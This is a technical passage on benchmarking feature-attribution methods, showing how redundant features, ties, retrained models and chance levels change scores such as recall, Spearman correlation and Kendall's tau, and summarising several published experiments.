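Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has variance 1. The data also include x₃, almost a copy of x₁, and x₄, a null feature. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat x₃ as an exact copy for now.

On its own, each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ explains a variance of 1. Removing x₁ costs nothing because x₃ can replace it, and the reverse is also true, but removing x₂ costs 1. For Shapley importance, whichever of x₁ and x₃ comes first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5. The last column shows how an explainer that returned the exact Shapley importances would score against each reference:

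| Reference | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Spearman for exact Shapley importances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal importance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Conditional importance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Shapley importance | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Coefficients of the formula | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The explainer gets three different scores even though it makes no errors. The Spearman correlation between the marginal and conditional importances is even lower, at 0.33.

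Recall at 2 depends on how the software breaks a tie. The exact Shapley importances put x₂ first and leave x₁ and x₃ tied for second. With x₁ and x₂ as the gold set, recall is 1.00 if the software ranks x₁ second and 0.50 if it ranks x₃ second. The chance level with four features is also 0.50.

The Spearman correlations are quite different when the copy is nearly exact instead of exact. If x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.99, the marginal importance of x₃ drops from 1 to 0.98, the conditional importance of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.02, and their Shapley importances become 0.51 and 0.49. These changes break the ties between x₁ and x₃, which raises the Spearman correlation between the marginal and conditional importances from 0.33 to 0.89. In a real dataset, sampling noise could easily hide or reverse differences of 0.02.

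The gold set of structurally important features can also change. It contains x₁ and x₂ when the correlation between x₁ and x₃ is 0.99, but only x₂ when x₁ and x₃ are identical, because either can then replace the other.

### A model that uses the copy

Now suppose the fitted model is f = x₂ + x₃. This model still explains 99% of the variance in y because x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.99. An explainer that correctly reports its coefficients gives x₂ and x₃ equal scores and gives the other two features zero. Its recall at 2 against the gold set of x₁ and x₂ is 0.50, and its Spearman correlation with the coefficients of the original formula is 0. A perfect description of the model therefore scores no better than chance on either measure.

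SHAP's two rules for filling in missing values give different answers for this model. Filling them in without regard to the known values gives x₁ no credit, which shows which inputs the model uses. Filling them in conditional on the known values splits the credit between x₁ and x₃, because x₃ can be predicted almost exactly from x₁. This second answer shows which inputs carry the information behind the model's predictions.

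### A proxy that helps only in combination

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which it is debatable whether a proxy should get any credit. The outcome is Y = ZW plus noise, where Z and W are independent standard normal variables. The third feature, Q, has a correlation of ρ with Z but does not enter the formula. For ρ = 0.8, the importances are:

| Definition | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
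| Structural | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

No feature predicts Y on its own, because Z doesn't help predict the product unless W is known. Q adds nothing once Z and W are both known, so its conditional importance is 0. But if W is known and Z is not, Q serves as a proxy for Z and explains ρ² = 0.64 of the variance. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so Q's Shapley importance is 0.64/6 ≈ 0.11.

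Crediting Q is therefore correct under the Shapley definition and wrong under the structural and conditional ones. Neither recall at 2 nor Spearman correlation would reveal the disagreement, because the conditional and Shapley importances both rank W first, Z second and Q third. Only a measure that uses the sizes of the scores, such as noise mass, would reveal it.

### Experiments with copied features

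Copying an important feature can push it down a Shapley ranking. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three binary features, where the outcome is positive if f₁ and at least one of f₂ and f₃ are positive. The Shapley importances are 0.65 for f₁ and 0.15 for each of the others. With three copies of f₁ added, each of the four identical features gets 0.15, while f₂ and f₃ rise to 0.18 each. f₁ therefore drops from first place to last, although the four identical features still total about 0.6.

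They then tested this on real data, using 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients to predict which of four subtypes each patient had. They ranked the genes by several methods, added three copies of each method's top gene, and ranked them again. The table shows the distance between the old and new rankings, based on Kendall's tau, where 0 means the order did not change.

| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
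|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Conditional | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Marginal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The Shapley ranking changed most at the top, where the gene in third place moved to first. The distance between the old and new rankings over all 50 genes was only 0.04, so a comparison of the whole rankings would have barely shown the change.

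MCI, the method Catav and colleagues propose, scores a feature by the largest amount it adds to any set of other features. Copying a feature does not change that maximum, so every copy keeps the full importance of the original. In the four-feature example, MCI would give (1, 1, 1, 0), the same as marginal importance. Unlike marginal importance, it would give Z and W full credit in the interaction example.

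Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, also argue that copies should get equal and undiminished importance when the aim is to learn about the data. They point out that a random forest may divide the importance between copies, while lasso, a linear model that can set weights to zero, may use only one. But they criticise MCI because the number of models it has to train grows exponentially with the number of features. MCI can also credit unrelated features, and it underestimates the importance of correlated features that interact.

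Giving every copy of a feature full credit suits explanations of the data but not of a particular model, because a gene that the model ignores could still rank first.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, make the opposite choice and give redundant features little credit. Their score measures the information a feature adds beyond a few closely related features, relative to the information in the whole group. They simulated household electricity use with four real drivers, then added between 5 and 40 near-copies of the strongest one. They measured the change in the order of the four drivers as one minus Kendall's tau, which is 0 for no change and 2 for a complete reversal.

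With 10 or more near-copies, the change was about 0.5 for MCIR and 1.3 for mutual information, which scores each feature on its own. Four drivers form only six pairs, so swapping one pair changes the value by 0.33, and MCIR's change amounts to one or two swaps. MCIR was more stable, but that does not make it more accurate here, because a near-copy reduces the information that only the original provides, and a score for unique information should change accordingly.

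A second experiment compared four methods on simulated data that included proxies for the real drivers. The results are averages over ten runs. The last column measures how quickly the model's accuracy fell when its top-ranked features were removed; higher values mean a faster fall.

| Method | Recall at 4 | Share of credit given to proxies | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 0.825 | 0.013 | 0.660 |
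| LOCO | 0.775 | 0.009 | 0.481 |
| LOCO weighted by region | 0.850 | 0.012 | 0.535 |
| Shapley effects | 0.375 | 0.661 | 0.680 |

Shapley effects had by far the lowest recall, but removing their top features damaged the predictions at least as much as removing MCIR's. The low recall therefore does not show that these features were uninformative. Shapley effects divide the explained variance among all the features that carry it, while the gold set contained only the original drivers. Sengupta and colleagues likewise treat the four methods as measures of different quantities.

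### Experiments with correlated features

An irrelevant feature can even outrank the relevant ones if it is correlated with several of them. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, generated data from Y = X₁ + X₂ plus noise and added three features that are not in the formula. They fitted random forests to 1,000 data points, scored each feature by how much its splits reduced the prediction error, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

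When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.8, X₁ and X₂ ranked in the top two. When the correlation between X₁ and X₂ was 0.5 and the others were still 0.8, all three extra features ranked above them. Recall at 2 for that average ranking would be 0, compared with a chance level of 0.40.

The marginal importances follow the same pattern. Each feature has a variance of 1, so its marginal importance is its squared covariance with Y. In the first case, this is 3.24 for X₁ and X₂, which puts them ahead of the extra features. In the second case, it is (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25 for X₁ and X₂, but (0.8 + 0.8)² = 2.56 for the extra features. The forest therefore separates the two groups correctly by marginal importance, even though its order is wrong according to the formula.

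Two methods can also err in opposite directions on the same data. In *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024) simulated ten features with known coefficients and varied the correlation between the first two, generating 1,000 datasets for each setting. In one scenario, the first three features had equal coefficients, and the third was independent of the rest.

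Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures the increase in error, ranked the correlated pair too high when applied to random forests. A second method replaces a feature with a knockoff, a synthetic substitute that keeps the feature's relationships with the other features but should be unrelated to the feature itself. Applied to a linear model, this method ranked the pair correctly up to a correlation of 0.5 and too low beyond that. The coefficients of a linear regression gave the right average ranks at every correlation tested, as expected when the true formula is linear.

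Liang and colleagues proved why the knockoffs fail for two normally distributed features. If the features have a correlation r above 0.5, the correlation between a feature and its knockoff is 2r − 1. At r = 0.9, this correlation is 0.8, so replacing the feature with its knockoff hardly changes the input and the feature looks unimportant. Some decline in measured importance would still be right if the reference were conditional importance, which also falls to zero as two features become identical.

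Redundancy also affects explanations of individual predictions. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on two informative features and explained it with SHAP. They then added two redundant features (random linear combinations of the first two) and two irrelevant ones, and trained a second network. The SHAP scores changed substantially, and adding up the parts did not recover the original scores. The second network may have used its inputs differently, so this does not prove that its SHAP scores were wrong.

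In another of their experiments, correlating the two informative features lowered the SHAP scores, but the drop almost disappeared when they used the original, uncorrelated data as SHAP's background. The drop had come from the background data rather than from a bias the model had learned, which suggests that some apparent effects of correlation have this simpler cause.

### A theorem about rankings and retrained models

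Choosing one definition of importance does not settle the order if retraining changes which feature the model uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated features cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
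- **Complete:** it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first more importance and some other model gives the second more. The authors call this the Rashomon property. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose one model that gives x₁ more importance than x₃, and another that does the opposite.
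2. A complete ranking must put one of the two features higher. Suppose it is x₁.
3. A stable ranking must then put x₁ above x₃ for both models.
4. A faithful ranking must put x₃ above x₁ for the second model, which is a contradiction.

The proof is short because a stable ranking, by this definition, cannot depend on the model. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each order has probability 1/2, so two independently trained models disagree on the order with probability 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. The observed rate of disagreement on a breast cancer dataset was 48%.

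Features with different effects can have a stable order. In simulations where two features had a correlation of 0.5, their order stopped flipping once their coefficients differed by 0.2. For a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in coefficients, one table in the paper gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives 0%, so it is unclear how much the effects of strongly correlated features must differ before their order is stable.

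Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequal the importances become in boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The first feature chosen from a correlated group absorbs most of the shared signal, which leaves less for the others. They derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between its importance and that of another feature in the group, where ρ is their correlation. They compared this with the number of splits on each feature in XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program:

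| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio from the formula | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

The formula greatly overstates the imbalance at high correlations. An adjusted version, 1/(1 − αρ²) with α fitted at about 0.6, is much more accurate for trees with one split.

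These results rest on different assumptions. The impossibility theorem needs only the Rashomon property, and the authors checked its proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The 50% flip rate also requires symmetric features and no exact ties, and the paper argues only informally that ties almost never occur. The ratio for boosted trees needs extra axioms, including that importance is proportional to the number of splits and that split counts follow a particular formula. Lean can check that the ratio follows from these axioms, but not whether real boosted trees satisfy them.

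A survey in the same paper found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. The authors consider this a lower bound because the survey had only 32% statistical power at its 10% threshold. The figure counts datasets, not pairs of features, so it does not mean that 68% of a typical ranking is unreliable.

### Consequences for a strict reference order

A reference that always ranks x₁ above x₃ lowers the scores of explainers that describe each model correctly. Suppose half of the retrained models use x₁, the other half use x₃, and the coefficients of the original formula are the reference. A perfect explainer then has a Spearman correlation of 1.00 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average correlation is 0.50. Its average recall at 2 is 0.75. An explainer that is faithful to every model cannot score higher on either average.

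Calculating a new reference for each trained model avoids this problem, because the reference no longer has to be stable and so can be both faithful and complete. The theorem limits benchmarks that use one strict order for many models, such as an order taken from the function that generated the data. It does not prevent a fair test on a single model whose workings are known.

### Scoring groups of features

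One remedy is to treat redundant features as a single group. In the four-feature example, the groups are {x₁, x₃}, {x₂} and {x₄}. The first group explains a variance of 1 on its own, removing it lowers the explained variance by 1, and its Shapley importance is also 1. All three definitions now agree that the groups' importances are (1, 1, 0).

The group has to be scored as a unit because its members' scores may not add up to the group's score. For {x₁, x₃}, the Shapley importances add up to the correct value of 1, but the marginal importances add up to 2 and the conditional importances to 0.

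Recall can count the gold groups with at least one member near the top. An explainer that ranks x₂ and x₃ highest then gets 1.00 instead of 0.50. The cutoff should count groups too, since otherwise x₁ and x₃ could take both top-two places and exclude x₂.

Sengupta and colleagues compare two top-k lists in a similar way, replacing each feature with its group and calculating the Jaccard overlap. Using groups does not always raise the overlap. On data from smartphone motion sensors, they compared the top 30 features from the full sample with those from 60% of it. Comparing groups instead of features raised MCIR's overlap from 0.627 to 0.655 but lowered SHAP's from 0.747 to 0.694. The overlap can fall because matching features in the same group count only once.

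The groups also depend on the minimum correlation required for grouping. As this threshold varied between 0.60 and 0.85, MCIR's group overlap ranged from 0.579 to 0.641. That spread is larger than many of the gaps between explainers, so researchers should choose the threshold before they see the scores.

Combining weakly correlated features can hide an important one. Liang and colleagues replaced their correlated pair with its average. At low correlations, the permutation and knockoff methods ranked this average lower than linear regression did. The effect was clearest when one of the two features was irrelevant, and it shrank as the correlation rose.

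Group scores also cannot show which member of a group a model uses. If postcode and income form a group, an auditor cannot tell from the group's score whether a lender's model relies on postcode, which may be a proxy for race. The auditor needs scores for individual features and a reference taken from the lender's own model.

### Allowing ties and averaging over models

A reference can also leave redundant features tied. Spearman correlation penalises an explainer for separating tied features, but pairwise rank agreement does not if it counts only the pairs in which the reference ranks one feature above the other. With the Shapley importances (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) as the reference, five of the six pairs count. Any ranking with x₂ first and x₄ last gets all five right, whichever of x₁ and x₃ it puts second.

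Explainers can also report ties, but they could then avoid errors by leaving difficult pairs unranked. Caraker and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that ranks two features only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. At a correlation of 0.5, just 0.2% of its rankings flipped, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs. A benchmark that allows ties should therefore report how many pairs each explainer left unranked.

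The remedy that Caraker and colleagues prefer is to retrain the model with different random seeds and average the absolute SHAP scores. In the four-feature example, if half of the models use x₁ and half use x₃, the averages are proportional to (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), the same as the Shapley importances. They tested the method on simulated data with ten features in two correlated groups, measuring how often pairs within a group changed order:

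| Method | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on one model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| SHAP on one model, with bootstrap samples | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| Average over 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

Bootstrapping the explanation of one model did not reduce the instability, because the instability came from differences between models. Averaging over models reduced it by a factor of four or five.

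But the single-model rates were far below 50%, so the models must have favoured the same feature fairly consistently in many of these pairs. Averaging makes such a preference clearer. If two features are exactly symmetric, averaging only brings their scores closer together, and which one ranks higher is still random. The authors therefore recommend testing whether the difference is significant and reporting a tie if it is too small.

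The number of models needed to order two features reliably grows quickly as the gap between their importances shrinks. By the paper's estimate, keeping the chance of a wrong order at 5% takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average gap and σ is its standard deviation across models. For two closely related measurements in the breast cancer dataset, the formula gives about 120 models. The observed flip rate was 29.8% with 25 models but zero with 50.

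An average of attributions over retrained models describes the training procedure, not any one model. If the model that rejected a loan application used x₃ but not x₁, an average that gives the two features equal credit is the wrong explanation for that rejection.

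## How scores change across datasets and model families

Raw scores from datasets with different numbers of features are not comparable. At k = 5, a random ranking has an expected recall of 0.71 with 7 features but only 0.08 with 60. Its expected Spearman correlation is 0 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0.41 with 7 features and 0.13 with 60.

Suppose an explainer ranks four of the five gold features in its top five on each of two datasets, for a recall of 0.80. On a dataset with 7 features, 52% of random rankings would do at least as well, compared with about one in 20,000 on a dataset with 60. Correcting for chance lowers the recall to 0.30 on the 7-feature dataset and 0.78 on the 60-feature dataset.

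Spearman correlation has no equally simple correction. Explainer B's mistake of ranking the most important feature fourth gives a correlation of 0.786 with 7 features and 0.9997 with 60. Comparing two explainers on the same dataset is therefore safer than comparing one explainer's scores on two datasets.

### Three causes of a changed score

Suppose an explainer's average Spearman correlation is 0.90 for a linear model and 0.60 for boosted trees, with the formula that generated the data as the reference. The drop could have three causes:

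- The trees learned something else. They may rely on a proxy, for instance, which a faithful explainer would report.
- The explainer works less well on trees, just as LIME did worse on non-linear tasks.
- The measure's chance level or ceiling moved, perhaps because one test had more features or more ties.

Here both models share the same data and reference, so a change in the measure is unlikely to explain the gap. To separate the other two causes, we can use each model's own importances as the reference instead of the formula. For SHAP values with ten features, that means running each model on all 1,024 combinations of present and missing features. If the explainer then scores 0.90 on the trees too, the trees had learned something other than the formula. If it still scores 0.60, the explainer is less accurate on trees.

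The new references may contain different ties, so the chance level and ceiling for each are also worth checking. If a benchmark changes the dataset, model and reference all at once, readers cannot separate their effects on the scores.

### A simulation with six models

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen changed only the model, using the same data and explainers throughout. They compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted-tree systems (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and elastic net. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that takes a dataset's labelled rows as context and predicts without further training.

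Their 48 scenarios combine two sample sizes (200 and 1,000 rows), two feature counts (10 and 50), three correlations within pairs of related features (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four formulas for the outcome:

- Linear: a sum of features.
- Threshold: a sum in which each term counts only when it is positive.
- Non-linear: a mix of squares, sines, absolute values and linear terms.
- Interaction: a sum of products of two terms.

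Each scenario has 50 generated datasets, in which 60% of the features are null. The rest are signals, redundant partners (each averaged with a signal in the formula), and proxies (not in the formula).

Each reference is an exact population importance, and each has an explainer that estimates the same quantity. Refitting the model on one feature at a time estimates marginal importance, and LOCO estimates conditional importance. SAGE estimates Shapley importance by dividing the model's predictive accuracy among the features. SAGE was too slow for 50 features, so its results cover only 10.

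The study reports F1, Spearman correlation and magnitude error. For F1, k equals the number of features with non-zero reference importance, so F1 is the same as recall at k. Spearman correlation leaves out the null features. Magnitude error is the root-mean-square difference between the scores and the reference, after rescaling each so that its absolute values sum to 1.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen left out the null features because the correlation would otherwise depend mostly on whether the explainer ranked them below the other features, as in the earlier example with 15 null features. But this leaves only four features to rank in half of the scenarios, and with four features a random ranking's correlation has a standard deviation of 0.58.

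These are the average results for the non-linear formula:

| Reference | Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | F1 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 | 0.549 |
| Marginal | Spearman | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.809–0.868 | −0.028 |
| Marginal | Magnitude error | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053–0.098 | 0.139 |
| Conditional | F1 | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.903–0.908 | 0.517 |
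| Conditional | Spearman | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.743–0.779 | 0.210 |
| Conditional | Magnitude error | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.027–0.031 | 0.163 |
| Shapley | F1 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.896–0.906 | 0.485 |
| Shapley | Spearman | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788–0.816 | −0.039 |
| Shapley | Magnitude error | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.057–0.061 | 0.207 |

The foundation models have their clearest lead on marginal importance, but some of that lead may come from how the researchers tuned the boosted trees. They tuned each boosted-tree system on all the features, trying ten random configurations, and then reused the settings and the number of trees for the single-feature fits. A model with that many trees can overfit a single feature. The foundation models needed no tuning, so they did not have this problem.

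The interaction formula suggests that the boosted trees overfit. No single feature predicts the outcome in that formula, so every marginal importance is 0 and the absolute scores should add up to 0. Divided by the outcome's variance, they added up to 1.7–6.5 for the boosted trees, 0.07 for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 for TabICLv2. The study does not show how much of the lead would remain if the trees were tuned separately for each set of features.

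The foundation models and boosted trees score almost the same on Shapley importance. SAGE used random sampling and only 128 rows of data, so differences of one or two hundredths could easily be noise.

### A reversal and a collapse

On conditional importance, the foundation models rank features better than the boosted trees on average, but F1 is about the same. For the interaction formula, average F1 is 0.82 for both foundation models and 0.79–0.83 for the boosted trees. However, the boosted trees score higher with 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, where their average F1 is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2.

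This reversal may matter less than it seems, because F1 gives all 15 gold features equal weight, even though ten of them belong to redundant pairs. By the study's formulas, losing any one of those ten would raise the lowest possible prediction error by only about 0.8% of the outcome's variance, compared with about 3% for each of the other five. The foundation models may have missed mainly features whose loss has little effect on prediction error.

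The cause of elastic net's drop is clearer. On the linear formula, its conditional F1 was 0.995, as high as any model's, so LOCO can work well with elastic net. On the interaction formula, its F1 fell to 0.365. Its prediction error there, after subtracting the unavoidable noise, was 0.808 of the outcome's variance, while a model that always predicted the average would get 0.80. Elastic net had learned almost nothing about the outcome, so its importances had little to do with the reference.

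Elastic net's average correlations also exclude runs where the correlation is undefined. These include the 288 LOCO runs and 34 of 300 SAGE runs for the interaction formula, and 23 of 600 runs for the non-linear formula.

### Ceilings that differ between formulas

Within each scenario, all six models are scored against the same reference, so differences in chance level or ceiling cannot explain the gaps between their scores. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish error from the model from error in estimating its importances, but measure only the total.

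Comparisons between formulas are less reliable. TabPFN-3's marginal Spearman correlation is 0.827 for the linear formula and 0.921 for the non-linear one, even though its predictions are much less accurate for the latter. The linear formula's correlation is lower at least partly because all its coefficients are 1, which creates many ties in the reference. The tie formula puts the highest possible correlation at about 0.93 on average for the linear formula, compared with 0.97 for the non-linear one.

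The linear importances can also be close together. With 10 features and a correlation of 0.9, the marginal importances of the non-null features are 1.00, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.81, so a small error can change their order. With the non-linear formula, they are 1.63, 1.63, 0.50 and 0.23.

How good a score is also depends on the ceiling. Elastic net's conditional Spearman correlation for the linear formula is 0.931, which is close to the best possible because the ceiling is about 0.93.

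The chance level also changes in some scenarios. With 200 rows and 50 features, the researchers saved time by running LOCO on only 10 of the 30 null features. This raised the chance level of conditional F1 from 0.30 to 0.50, so those scores are not comparable with the scores for 1,000 rows.

### Agreement on relational databases

In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) compared explainers on four relational databases, which store data in several linked tables. Each database had one regression task and one classification task. For each task, they used two networks: a transformer and a graph network, which passes information between linked rows.

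One study compared four explainers. One replaces a single column at a time with an uninformative value, two approximate Shapley values, and the fourth, mask learning, searches for a small set of columns that preserves the predictions. Most of the explainers agreed closely on the regression tasks but much less on the classification tasks. Agreement depended more on the type of task than on the type of network. Neely and colleagues, by contrast, found that explainers agreed far less on a transformer than on a BiLSTM.

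Both tasks on a database use the same columns, so the number of columns cannot explain the difference between them. The study has no reference importances, so it cannot show whether the explainers are less accurate on classification. The classification models may instead rely on many columns of similar importance, which would make the ranking of those columns less stable. With only four tasks of each type, the difference could also come from the particular outcomes the models had to predict.

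The similarity measure also has a chance level that depends on k. It gives every column outside the top k the same rank, adds up the differences in rank, and rescales the total so that identical rankings score 1 and top-k lists with nothing in common score 0. For random rankings of many columns without ties, the expected similarity is about

q − q²/3

where q is k divided by the number of columns. This is 0.05 when k covers 5% of the columns, 0.19 at 20% and 0.67 at 100%. Two complete rankings in exactly opposite orders would still have a similarity of about 0.50. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues report that agreement on regression tasks grew stronger as k increased, but some increase would occur even between random rankings.

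Ties caused another problem. In a task about Formula 1 drivers' future finishing positions, all four explainers gave their highest score to the column of past finishing positions. But mask learning gave the same score to several other columns, and breaking the tie alphabetically put that column fourth, so a top-three list would have left it out.

### Agreement between language models

Researchers often cannot inspect commercial language models, so they may study an open model instead. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested whether attributions carry over from one model to another. They gave 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the log-odds of the answer changed.

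They compared these changes for all 55 pairs of models. The squared Pearson correlation, r², ranged from 0.031 to 0.826. The medians depend on the calculation:

| Calculation | Median over pairs of models |
|---|---|
| r², all sentences pooled | 0.451 |
| r², pooled after subtracting each prompt's average | 0.473 |
| Spearman, all sentences pooled | 0.392 |
| Spearman, calculated for each prompt and averaged | 0.406 |

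Pooling made little difference here, so differences between prompts did not inflate the agreement. Pooling mattered more when Chlenski and colleagues predicted the size of one model's attribution from the size of an open model's internal response to a deletion. The Spearman correlation was 0.489 with pooling and 0.385 within prompts.

The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation had a larger effect. An r² of 0.451 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.67, far above the Spearman correlation of 0.392. Many sentences have almost no effect on the answer, so their order is mostly noise. Even between two runs of GPT-4o, the Spearman correlation was only 0.869, while the Pearson correlation was 0.953.

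The researchers estimated the chance level of agreement by shuffling one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The median r² was still 0.175, mainly because deleting the question moves both models away from their answers. For sentences in the passage, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so most of the agreement there depended on the sentences' content.

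Splitting the questions into groups also reversed one of the main comparisons:

| Questions | Median r² for answers | Median r² for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is true, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is false, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Across all the questions, the models agree more on their answers than on their attributions, but the last two rows show the reverse. Much of the agreement on answers comes from the difference between true and false questions, which disappears within each group. Keeping only the questions that both models got right also narrows the range of answers, which tends to lower their correlation, so the reversal is probably smaller than those rows suggest.

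Agreement also varied from prompt to prompt. Qwen 2.5-14B identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time on the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, and 47% of the time on the rest.

### Reversals hidden by an average

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, show how much one explainer's scores can vary across datasets. Their explainer is a tabular foundation model that estimates SHAP values from a dataset and a model's predictions, without running the model. They tested it on a random forest and a neural network for each of 11 datasets, using exact SHAP values as the reference. The main results are Pearson correlations, and the appendix gives Spearman correlations:

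| Dataset | Features | Forest: Pearson | Forest: Spearman | Network: Pearson | Network: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 0.897 | 0.923 | 0.880 | 0.920 |
| Hepatitis | 4 | 0.643 | 0.434 | 0.485 | −0.182 |
| Heart Disease | 5 | 0.580 | 0.466 | 0.557 | 0.466 |
| Contraceptive | 5 | 0.479 | 0.518 | 0.530 | 0.522 |
| Heart | 6 | 0.641 | 0.573 | 0.463 | 0.405 |
| Annealing | 6 | 0.443 | 0.298 | 0.338 | 0.306 |
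| Thyroid | 6 | 0.317 | 0.672 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| Abalone | 7 | 0.177 | 0.373 | 0.114 | 0.185 |
| German Credit | 7 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| Echocardiogram | 8 | 0.397 | 0.373 | 0.490 | 0.534 |
| Flags | 10 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.058 | 0.244 |

The Pearson correlation tends to fall as the number of features rises. On synthetic data with 50 features, the average was only 0.13. A changing chance level does not explain the trend, because a random guess has an expected correlation of 0 regardless of the number of features.

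The results also depend on the measure and the model. For the random forest, Thyroid ranks eighth by Pearson correlation and second by Spearman correlation. On Hepatitis, the Spearman correlation is positive for the forest and negative for the network, probably because the two models use the features differently. ExplainerPFN has no access to the inner workings of either model, and two models can make the same predictions but have different SHAP values.

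Fonseca and Stoyanovich also report the Jaccard overlap of the top k features, with k set to a third of the number of features, rounded down. This keeps the chance level between 0.18 and 0.25 on all 11 datasets. With k fixed at 2, the chance level would fall from 0.39 with four features to 0.14 with ten. For the random forest on Abalone, ExplainerPFN's overlap is 0.10, below the chance level of 0.21, although its Spearman correlation is 0.373. The two measures can differ partly because the overlap doesn't depend on the attributions' signs.

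An average over datasets can hide which explainer usually does better. The researchers also gave an ordinary TabPFN model ten rows with their SHAP values and had it predict the values for the remaining rows. For the random forest, TabPFN's Spearman correlation averages 0.509 over the 11 datasets, and ExplainerPFN's averages 0.453. But ExplainerPFN is ahead on seven of the datasets, by an average of 0.08, and trails on the other four by an average of 0.30. Leaving out only Echocardiogram and Flags would put ExplainerPFN ahead on average, at 0.486 to 0.472.

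The results for individual datasets are more useful for choosing an explainer. ExplainerPFN scores higher than TabPFN on all four datasets with four or five features and lower on both datasets with eight or more. Eleven datasets are too few to establish this as a rule, but someone with a ten-feature dataset and ten known SHAP explanations would have some reason to choose TabPFN.

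## Measures that weight the top ranks or keep the magnitudes

Explainer A scores higher than B on recall at 3, but B scores higher on Spearman correlation. Recall ignores the order within the top group, Spearman correlation penalises an error at the bottom as heavily as one at the top, and neither uses the sizes of the attribution scores. Other measures correct one or two of these faults, but each has its own weakness.

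### Kendall's tau-b and the footrule

Kendall's tau compares features in pairs. The version called tau-b adjusts for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, D is the number in opposite orders, and N is the total number of pairs. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second rankings. Without ties, tau-b equals ordinary tau, which is 0.29 for A and 0.79 for B. Because tau doesn't square rank differences, one large displacement affects it less than it affects Spearman correlation.

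The adjustment does not remove the ceiling that null features create. With five relevant features and 15 null ones, the reference orders 85 of the 190 pairs. A correct explainer that gives no tied scores gets 85/√(85 × 190) = 0.669, which is below the Spearman ceiling of 0.761. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that statisticians usually treat a tie as missing information about a true order. Null features have no true order, so counting only the 85 pairs that the reference orders is more suitable. The correct explainer then gets 1.00, and one that reverses the order of the five relevant features gets 0.76.

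Spearman's footrule adds up the rank differences without squaring them:

F = Σ|R − S|

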